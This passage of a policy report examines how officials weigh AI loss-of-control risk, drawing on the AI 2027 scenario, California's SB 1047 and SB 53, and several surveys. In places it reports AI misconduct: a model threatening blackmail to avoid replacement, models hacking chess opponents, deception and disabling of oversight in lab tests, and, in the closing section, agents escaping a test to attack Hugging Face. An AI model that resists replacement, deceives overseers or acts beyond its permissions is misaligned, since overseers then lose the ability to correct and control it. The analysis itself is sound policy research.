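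Sceptics also doubt that a machine could talk people into giving up so much power. AI 2027 anticipates this objection and says its plot doesn't need superhuman persuasion, and would work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. But that level of skill rarely gets anyone control of an army, so fear of China and years of apparently good behaviour by AI must mostly explain the handover.

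Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered the broadest alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as AI 2027. They compared AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world. They argued that inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting organisations to adopt them are separate steps, and that adoption is usually slow. Hospitals and armies are especially cautious because mistakes are dangerous. In their view, people can also keep control of AI with familiar tools such as auditing, monitoring and limited permissions, so governments should concentrate on making society resilient.

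Slow adoption is less of an objection to the first part of the story, because OpenBrain uses its best systems internally and doesn't have to wait for hospitals or ministries. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI research can advance so far without slow feedback from the outside world. Their argument about slow adoption is a bigger problem for the months after the vote. By December 2027, cabinet officials and military leaders with access to Agent-5 rely on it for hours a day, only weeks after OpenBrain first deployed it internally. That would be extraordinarily fast for a government, even with a rival close behind.

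Despite their differences, members of both groups published a joint article in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that governments needed the capacity to track the AI industry and should watch for secret, rapid automation of AI research. An official could therefore prepare for that possibility without deciding which group's forecast was right.

### How the forecast has fared

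In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed their 2025 predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. The table shows when the later milestones would occur if everything after April 2025 happened at that pace. These dates are simple arithmetic, not Lifland and Kokotajlo's forecasts.

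| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Date at 65 per cent of the pace |
|---|---|---|
| AI codes better and faster than the best human | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| AI matches that standard in all AI research | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| AI is vastly better than the best human AI researcher | November 2027 | April 2029 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | May 2029 |

A delay of one to one and a half years is small for a forecast of this kind, but the average combines measures that matter for different reasons. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, according to a reply from the graders' side on the blog Second Thoughts. The result for "uplift", how much AI speeds up developers' work, was much worse. The AI Futures Project explained that it had published the scenario before a METR study found that AI tools could slow programmers down. Its revised estimate of uplift for late 2025 was about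 the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

Uplift matters more than revenue because the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. A company can earn a lot from systems that answer customers' questions but do little to speed up its research. If uplift grows later than expected, the dramatic events of 2027 could be delayed by more than the 65 per cent figure suggests. The delay could also be shorter, because uplift could still grow quickly after a late start.

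Most of these grades came from the forecasters themselves. They reported results that counted against their predictions, but they also chose which measures to include and how to weight them. The UN panel's July 2026 estimate of how fast task lengths were doubling provides a useful outside check, and the forecasters' four-month figure for recent progress was at the fast end of the panel's range.

Sceptics have also made testable predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) called the scenario "way off" and predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself and nothing particularly scary would have happened. The agent incidents of summer 2026 already count against the second prediction, though they fall far short of a takeover. As of October 2026, it was too early to say which side was right about the scenario's most important months, which had not yet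 happened.

### Why accurate dates would not confirm the takeover

The two endings of AI 2027 share the same story up to October 2027, then diverge with one committee's vote. Humans die in one ending and stay in control in the other. If every event before the split came true, that would be equally good evidence for both.

If the predictions about capabilities in AI 2027 prove accurate, officials should worry more about a takeover. Suppose an official sees a 20 per cent chance that these capabilities arrive by 2030, and a 25 per cent chance of a takeover if they do, which makes the chance of both 5 per cent. If the capabilities arrive, the official should raise the estimated chance of a takeover to 25 per cent, but would need other evidence to raise it further. If they arrived later than predicted, say in 2032, a takeover could still follow, although people would have had more time to prepare.

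Whether a system's goals match its developers' intentions is much harder to grade than its test scores. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that "aligned" is "a claim, not a measurement". Good behaviour doesn't prove that a system is aligned, because a misaligned one can behave the same way. In AI 2027's race ending, people trust the misaligned AI more with each week that passes without treachery.

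Some of the scenario's other assumptions are easier to check. AI 2027 says its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the systems that automate AI research still reasoned mostly in readable English. An official could ask companies whether their most capable models still do, whether an AI system helps design and test its own successor, and who could shut that system down on evidence as ambiguous as the evidence against Agent-4.

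## California's two bills: from hypothetical harm to legal definition

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, also cites the AI 2027 scenario, in a footnote about how soon AGI might arrive. The footnote shows only that someone on the staff knew of the scenario. The bill itself is better evidence of what officials will act on, because a law imposes costs.

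California state senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills about catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. He signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

### What each bill counted as a catastrophe

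The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was about "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also included harm on that scale from a model acting with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if the same conduct by a human would have been a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

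Because of the comparison with a human criminal, a court would not have had to decide whether a machine can intend anything. But the same act can be a crime or an accident depending on the person's state of mind, so the court would still have had to decide what state of mind to assume for the imagined human.

The definitions in SB 1047 do not use the phrase "loss of control". The nearest equivalent is a safety incident in which a model starts "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" or its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) escape. An incident counts only if it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm, so a chatbot answering in the wrong language would not qualify.

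SB 53 names loss of control directly. By the committee's account, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", including "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this category as also covering major property damage.

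Both bills use a weaker sense of loss of control than the international safety reports, because neither requires that control be hard to regain. SB 53 instead requires that the loss of control cause harm. Suppose a model copies itself to an outside server, and engineers delete the copy two days later before anyone is hurt. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to report this if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, as the committee describes it, the developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls and shown a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 53, the later law, names loss of control but covers fewer of the early failures that might warn of it than SB 1047 did.

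### The dispute over hypothetical harm

Supporters of SB 1047 mostly talked about misuse. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned of attacks on infrastructure and the development of dangerous weapons. They added that autonomous agents would compound these risks, and that some catastrophic risks could emerge within years. They thought the risks "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing, but admitted that the exact nature and timing were uncertain.

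The four professors also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company would have to pay for audits, tests and legal advice even if no catastrophe ever happened.

In a letter to Wiener, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also objected that the bill relied on standards and tests that did not yet exist, and argued that no entrepreneur would build on an AI system whose developer could switch it off.

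Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that risks of the "Terminator" kind "are not the focus of this legislation". He pointed to new pathogens and cyberattacks that could shut down the power grid or the banks. He also said the shutdown duty covered only models in the developer's possession, which is consistent with the final text. The duty would still have affected businesses that used a model on its developer's servers.

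By presenting the bill this way, Wiener avoided defending the idea that an AI system might act against people on its own. A legislator could vote for SB 1047 out of concern about pathogens and have no opinion about rogue AI. But the bill also covered autonomous crimes and escaped models. Designers of several crisis exercises similarly placed AI among threats that security officials already knew.

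On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom. Government Technology's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* quotes their view that the bill offered "very little public safety benefit". Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the state Assembly that AI safety was an unsolved technical problem and that the evidence did not support such a restrictive law. They thought governments should prevent AI-assisted weapons by controlling the physical tools needed to make them. Such controls might stop someone from building a biological weapon but would do little about a cyberattack or a model that acted without instructions.

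Technology industry critics were blunter. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* dismissed them as "science fiction fantasies" and compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*.

These critics made different complaints. NetChoice's was about precedent, which is weak evidence when the technology is only a few years old. Lofgren's point about missing tests was stronger, but it concerned whether companies could comply, and a lack of tests doesn't make a danger less likely. Chamber of Progress came closest to denying that the scenarios were plausible, but it relied on their resemblance to films. None of the complaints was specific to loss of control, since the critics considered even AI-assisted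 weapons hypothetical.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve and agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He objected mainly that SB 1047 selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would impose strict standards on even the basic functions of large models. He wanted the law to consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

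He also wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of how AI capabilities were developing. Researchers can supply such an analysis before a catastrophe. But he praised efforts to guard against "demonstrable risks" and did not explain how a risk that had never caused harm could qualify.

Newsom's veto message does not discuss AI systems that act on their own, so it is poor evidence of what he thought about loss of control. It does show that he accepted the need to prepare for a catastrophe but still vetoed the bill.

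### What counts as evidence before a catastrophe

Newsom then convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's findings in June 2025. The group took no position on any bill. It drew on case studies, empirical research, modelling and simulations, according to *California Takes Another Crack at Regulating AI*, so it did not treat past disasters as the only relevant evidence.

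The group advised policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The test works well for weapons, because a chatbot that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger, and both bills excluded harm from information that was already public. The test is less helpful for loss of control. Almost all of that risk is new, since a search engine doesn't try to evade its operators, but knowing this doesn't help policymakers estimate how large the risk is.

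The group relied on laboratory tests for its evidence on loss of control. According to the National Law Review, its report documents attempts to disable oversight, "strategic deception", and "alignment scheming", in which a system appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The group considered these behaviours harmless so far but possible signs of later harm. The findings show that some systems can behave this way in tests, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

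The group also compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. It argued that developers know the most about their models' risks and that policymakers need that information. The comparison only partly fits, because tobacco companies had evidence of a disease that was already killing people, while an AI company can't disclose how often loss of control happens if nobody knows.

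In its analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave legislators several examples of such behaviour. Models losing at chess had sometimes tried to hack the opposing program to make it forfeit. In another experiment, researchers told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail him. The committee also retold "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an enchanted broom fetches water until it floods the workshop. But it listed loss of control among the "less-established" risks, noted that the behaviour came from research settings, and acknowledged that experts disagreed considerably about the danger.

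### From liability to disclosure

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener amended SB 53 the month after the working group's final report, adding disclosure rules based on the group's findings. The table compares the amended bill with SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as amended in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it |
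| Shutdown | Be able to shut down every copy the developer controls | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

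SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least $10 million. The penalty would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though the state could also have sought damages. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

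SB 53 has one demanding requirement about loss of control, which covers models that large developers use internally. Developers must explain how they manage the risk that such a model will get around oversight, and regularly send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps its most dangerous systems in-house, and a law limited to public releases would not cover them. But developers write the summaries themselves, and the state has no auditor to check them.

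Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law?* interprets SB 53 as a way to build the evidence needed for later regulation. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents every year. If the loss-of-control category covers only incidents that hurt somebody, a year with no reports could mean that every model stayed under control, or that some escaped control without hurting anyone. Some of those escapes may be reported under the deception category, but only if developers notice the deception.

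### Greater credibility or lower cost

The outcomes may have differed because officials had come to find loss of control more credible. The legislative findings in SB 1047 mentioned people using AI to create weapons. Those in SB 53 list "loss of control" beside hacking and biological attacks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Legislators had at least become willing to name the danger in a statute. Researchers had also produced new evidence since the veto, including the chess and blackmail experiments.

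Legislators had already passed the stricter bill in 2024, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom, not the legislature, changed position; he had said in 2024 that the danger justified action. The state Senate's 37–0 vote for SB 53 doesn't show that support had grown, because senators voted before Wiener added the disclosure rules.

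The other explanation is that the obligations became less demanding, and the record of amendments supports it. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators dropped the independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and limited some categories of incident to those that caused actual harm. The working group's influence can't explain all of these changes, because the group had stressed independent evaluation.

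Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 also suggests that he accepted it because its obligations were lighter than SB 1047's. SB 53 still selects models by computing power, which was his main objection to SB 1047, and it adds a revenue threshold although the working group had cautioned against rules based on a developer's size. He may have thought a badly drawn boundary mattered less in a law that mainly required disclosure.

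Companies also had less to object to. Anthropic supported SB 53, writing in a letter reproduced in the committee's analysis that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. Three business groups that wanted further changes complained about trade secrets, deadlines and fines. In the published part of their letter, they didn't call the danger hypothetical, and they argued that the bill neglected "very real risks" from smaller developers. The danger may have become more credible, or the groups may just have found the argument useful for extending the bill to their competitors.

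An official who opposed the costlier bill can support the cheaper one without changing their estimate of the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a governor sees a 5 per cent chance of a $1 billion catastrophe. The governor would veto a law that costs $20 million and prevents 10 per cent of the loss, because it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20 per cent. But the governor would sign a $500,000 law that prevents 2 per cent of the loss, since that is worthwhile at any chance above 2.5 per cent.

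The 2025 bill's lighter requirements are therefore the better-supported explanation for why Newsom signed it after vetoing SB 1047. Greater credibility of the loss-of-control scenarios may also have contributed, but we can't tell how much from his decisions or the legislature's votes, because the bill's strictness and the evidence changed at the same time. Sending him SB 1047 again in 2025 would have been a clearer test.

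### New York, the European Union and Congress

In 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, with heavier obligations than SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that the bill defined risks and incidents much as SB 53 does, but allowed only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These were the terms before Governor Kathy Hochul acted on the bill. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

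The European Union's code of practice goes beyond disclosure. As Stix and colleagues explain, it classes loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess and mitigate. Its definition of loss of control doesn't require anyone to be hurt. Signing the code is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category.

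The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in Congress, would direct the Department of Energy to evaluate how likely loss of control and other adverse incidents are. Congress does not appear to have passed it by October 2026. An official probability estimate would be valuable because SB 1047 and SB 53 refer to "unreasonable" or "material" risks without giving a number. But the bill defines loss of control broadly enough to include everyday errors. Unless the department estimated severe cases separately, it would have to report that loss of control was practically certain, and Congress would learn nothing about the likelihood of the cases it worries about.

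## What national security practitioners say when surveyed

No government has yet published an official estimate of how likely loss of control is, but in 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), which ran the Washington exercise about a suspected incident at an AI company, surveyed people who advise governments. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 American practitioners, including people who have worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent. Because this estimate is so high, the exact wording of the question matters.

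### Who answered

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and took suggestions from participants about whom else to invite. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed the survey, which had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes. IST offered each person $150. About 87 per cent had served in the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service, and the group included former under secretaries and retired generals. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-wrote the survey report, said at its launch that her organisation had found such practitioners very difficult to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

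Among the respondents, 93 per cent had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 per cent handled AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. More than half listed technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, compared with 16 per cent for intelligence. The survey is therefore better evidence of what AI specialists in the security world think than of what a typical general or ambassador thinks.

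Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably over-represents people who consider AI an important issue. In the survey, 87 per cent of respondents put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10 per cent or more. By a rough calculation, if everyone who was invited but didn't take part would have given a lower figure, the share among all those invited would be about 28 per cent. That assumption is extreme, but a milder version could easily be true.

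### When they expect AGI

IST defined AGI-like systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents gave the dates by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that such systems would exist. The median of the 50 per cent dates was 2032, and 80 per cent of respondents gave 2035 or earlier. The median for the step from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, although 20 respondents said that it would never happen.

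Seventeen people gave dates in an impossible order, for example a 90 per cent date earlier than their 50 per cent date, and two more had apparently reversed the labels. About one practitioner in six therefore had trouble expressing uncertainty this way, which is a reason not to read much into small differences in the other probabilities they gave.

The report describes these dates as close to those of professional forecasters, citing the AI Futures Project and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. But the Metaculus question is about the first "weakly general" AI system, which sounds like a lower standard than human-level ability in every domain. Practitioners who work on AI policy may also have read the published forecasts, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. Some practitioners rejected the exercise altogether, and one argued that AI companies manipulate the definition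 of AGI to attract investment.

### What "outside human control" meant

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has described its main result on loss of control in three ways. In its report, the median respondent put the probability at 33 per cent. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), instead states that 33 per cent of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control "with no way to regain it". Mauro records that lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili said at the launch that respondents were "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years".

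The third description doesn't fit the published figures. A median of 33 per cent means that at least half of the respondents put the chance at 33 per cent or lower, and only about a quarter put it at 75 per cent or higher. The second description gives a share of people, but the median is a probability. The two numbers could be equal by coincidence, but the press release more likely misdescribes the median.

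The press release's extra words, "with no way to regain it", matter more than the arithmetic because they limit the question to loss of control in the strict sense. Without them, the question could be about autonomy. An air-defence system that selects targets faster than its crew can follow is arguably outside human control, even though the crew can switch it off. An AI system that has copied itself to servers nobody can find is outside human control in a much more serious way. A respondent could give the first a 90 per cent chance and the second a 2 per cent chance without contradiction. The report's appendices don't reproduce the questionnaire, so readers can't tell which version the respondents saw.

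The answers also varied widely. The middle half ran from 15 to 75 per cent, and they clustered towards the two ends. This could be because half the respondents had autonomy in mind and answered about 75 per cent, while the other half were thinking of escape and answered about 15 per cent, or because respondents understood the question in the same way but disagreed about the answer.

Other parts of the survey suggest that many respondents had something milder than irreversible loss of control in mind. Only 26 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. When asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 12 per cent wanted to prioritise safety strongly, while 29 per cent favoured speed to some degree. Someone who saw a one-in-three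 chance of permanently losing control within a decade would have a strong reason to choose safety. This evidence is not conclusive, because such a person could still favour speed out of fear that China would get there first.

When respondents ranked the threats AI poses to national security, 72 per cent put misuse by adversaries in their top three, and 39 per cent included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems. This second threat, which does not require an AI system to escape, is close to what Bengio called passive loss of control.

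IST asked whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. Nobody was highly confident, 28 per cent were somewhat confident, 26 per cent were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and 48 per cent said it depended entirely on implementation. (The published shares add up to 102 per cent.) The last answer is reasonable, since an operator who can revoke a system's credentials is in a very different position from one who can't find the system. Only 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts, answered the optional section containing this question, though the report's opening discussion presents the results as the views of respondents in general.

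### The 61 per cent who found the risk unacceptable

The press release led with the finding that a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. IST got this result by comparing two answers. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and they gave the highest risk of catastrophe they thought worth accepting for the wealth and strategic advantage of leading in AI.

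Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave definite answers to both questions. The published percentages imply that 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine put it in the same range and 22 put it lower. The 61 per cent combines the first two groups, which total 34 people, or about 31 per cent of all respondents. Only 45 per cent of the 56 put the risk higher than their limit, so the report is wrong where it says that most respondents do.

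The question also wasn't specifically about loss of control, although Tkeshelashvili described it that way at the launch. A pandemic that terrorists engineered with AI would count as a catastrophe too, and these practitioners ranked misuse as the highest threat. We can't tell from the figure how many of them had escaped AI systems in mind.

Respondents can also be among the 61 per cent because they tolerate little risk, even if they don't estimate the risk to be high. About 35 per cent of respondents would accept less than a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. One of them who puts the risk at 2 per cent is among the 61 per cent, while someone who expects a 15 per cent risk and would accept 20 per cent is not. Another 24 per cent of respondents were too uncertain to name a limit.

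The comparison is still useful because it is a more direct measure than a probability alone of whether respondents think a risk deserves action. Having them divide a budget between threats would have been more direct still, but IST's only budget question had them divide 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI with other technologies.

### The partnership with the Future of Life Institute

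IST ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. That organisation would probably welcome evidence that security officials are worried. IST states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the report includes findings that are awkward for such a campaign, including low estimates of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in eliciting probability estimates, also worked on the survey.

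Any influence is more likely to have come from the choice of subject and from who agreed to take part. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer* page, which announced the project, opens with the claim that AI is advancing "faster than our ability to govern it" and lists a catastrophic loss of control among the topics. Practitioners who thought these concerns were exaggerated had less reason to spend 40 minutes on the questions. The publicity also tended to make the results sound more alarming than they look in the report's tables, so the tables are the better source to quote.

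### A baseline from before the summer's incidents

The survey closed on 15 July 2026, one day before Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. Tkeshelashvili suggested in the press release that the findings could serve as a baseline, and said she was sure the incidents would have influenced the results. That is plausible, but only a second survey could show whether estimates rose, and by how much.

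IST began collecting survey answers just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it chose to withhold, and several respondents wrote that they had shortened their forecasts in recent months. The survey is therefore not a baseline from a calm period. To measure the effect of the incidents, IST would need to put the same questions to the same people. A new group of volunteers might include more people alarmed by the incidents, which would raise the average even if nobody had changed their mind.

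An older survey shows how much officials' attitudes can change in a year. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, questioned 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after it. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 per cent. Hatz and colleagues couldn't rule out other causes, but ChatGPT's release was probably the biggest change in the public discussion of AI during those months.

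Those local officials were very different from IST's respondents. Most thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52 per cent felt too poorly informed to make them. They worried about surveillance and misinformation, which 83 and 69 per cent respectively expected AI to increase. The survey's main findings don't include a probability of loss of control, so they don't show whether local officials found it less credible than IST's specialists did.

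### Why other surveys seem to contradict this one

IST's respondents can look either alarmed or relaxed, depending on the comparison. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters between 19 May and 10 June 2026, while IST was still collecting answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a late 2025 survey of 272 AI experts from many countries by a team at MIT and the University of Queensland. In another survey, only 3 per cent of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry.

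| Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IST's practitioners | Will AI operate outside human control within ten years? | Median of 33 per cent |
| IST's practitioners | Will AI cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Will an AI-driven event kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050? | Median of 62 per cent |
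| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Will an AI-related catastrophe kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period, by 2050? | Median of 1 per cent if AI progress is slow, 5 per cent if it is rapid |
| MIT's panel | Will AI with dangerous capabilities cause more than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm by late 2030? | Mean of 21.5 per cent |
| AI researchers | What worries you most? | 3 per cent named existential risk |

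The two results from the Forecasting Research Institute are the most instructive because they share a panel and a deadline. The experts' estimate was 62 per cent for an event with a death toll of 50, and 5 per cent or less for one with a death toll of about 800 million. They most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires an AI system to escape anyone's control. A newspaper could accurately report either that experts think an AI disaster is more likely than not or that they think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely.

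The MIT panel's figures look much higher. If nobody takes further precautions, the experts saw more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 risks. The risks overlap, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. Doing so would give at least an 85 per cent chance of a catastrophe by late 2030, which hardly anyone believes. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helped make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons & cyberattacks". Tversky and Koehler's experiments also suggest that people who judge many possibilities separately will give totals that are too high.

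In the MIT study, a catastrophe could also be purely financial. The study's figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise. If nine of ten experts say 1 per cent and the other says 91 per cent, the mean is 10 per cent but the median is 1 per cent. The panel answered in three rounds and saw one another's reasons between rounds, which can correct misunderstandings but also makes the answers less independent. Tkeshelashvili is among the study's many co-authors, most of whom took part as experts, so the MIT and IST surveys don't represent two entirely separate communities.

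The risk closest to loss of control on MIT's list is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, includes in this category systems that use deception to seek power or spread copies of themselves. The experts did not place it among the five most severe risks. They placed "dangerous capabilities" first, but that category covers misuse and accidents as well as misalignment.

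The 3 per cent figure for AI researchers comes from a different kind of question, which asked them to choose their greatest worry. If 100 researchers each saw a 10 per cent chance of human extinction but worried more about misinformation, which is already happening, none of them would name existential risk. Similarly, some 87 per cent of respondents to IST's survey agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from public data, but according to the press release only 6 per cent ranked this among the top three threats.

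The 3 per cent a sceptic might quote and the 33 per cent an advocate might quote therefore do not necessarily show that the people surveyed disagree. To help an official judge how probable loss of control is, a survey question should name the event, set a deadline and specify whether people could recover. Of the questions in the table, IST's would have come closest if it had included the press release's wording.

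### Counting what legislators say

IST published only combined results, so readers can't separate out the answers of the 16 or so respondents who had worked in or for Congress. Another approach is to count public statements. In mid-2026, an advocate who runs a think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk said 40 serving members of Congress (about 7 per cent of the 535) had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, compared with a handful in early 2023.

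The advocate added that the number was doubling roughly every five and a half months, which can't be true of the whole period. Growth from five members to 40 in about 40 months is three doublings, or one about every 13 months. Even starting from one member, each doubling would have taken more than seven months. The faster rate might describe a recent stretch.

A member's public mention of a subject is weak evidence of what they believe about it. The count combines two subjects, so a member who wants America to build AGI before China could be on the list without having thought about loss of control. A member can also raise the subject to dismiss it, or because a witness just brought it up. The total will rise when committees hold more hearings on AI, even if nobody's opinion changes.

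Silence about a risk doesn't show disbelief in it either. The same advocate described a joint submission that about ten organisations made to an international consultation. Most of them had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, but the submission named no specific risk because the drafters feared that officials who disagreed about one would dismiss the whole letter. A legislator who worries about sounding foolish has a similar reason to say nothing.

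The advocate counted only about three members at the most committed stage and named Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders, all of whom had introduced legislation. Introducing a bill takes more effort than making a remark, so it is better evidence that they think the danger deserves action. However, sponsoring a bill with little chance of passing is a much smaller commitment for a legislator than enacting a law is for a government.

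Figures for other countries are harder to find. In Canada, by the advocate's account, one campaigner from the group ControlAI got a cross-party group of MPs to sign a public statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. Signing is stronger evidence of an MP's view than mentioning the subject, because the signatories endorsed a particular text. But a list of signatories doesn't show how many MPs the campaigner approached or why the others declined.

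The advocate's team searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance and found that fewer than 1 per cent explicitly mentioned existential risk. A reader who checked for broader concerns about loss of control put the share at about 7 per cent. The two counts differ for the same reason the surveys do. The submissions came largely from organisations, not legislators. An anonymous survey of legislators in several countries would be more informative than any of these counts, particularly if it asked separately about AI that acts without approval and AI that people have tried and failed to stop.

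## The unauthorised attacks by AI agents in 2026 and how officials read them

On 16 July 2026, the day after the Institute for Security and Technology closed its survey, Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. By 20 July, OpenAI had evidence that the intruder was a large group of its own AI agents. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack, and they had got out of the test and attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Some officials had already discussed rogue AI attacks as a hypothetical.

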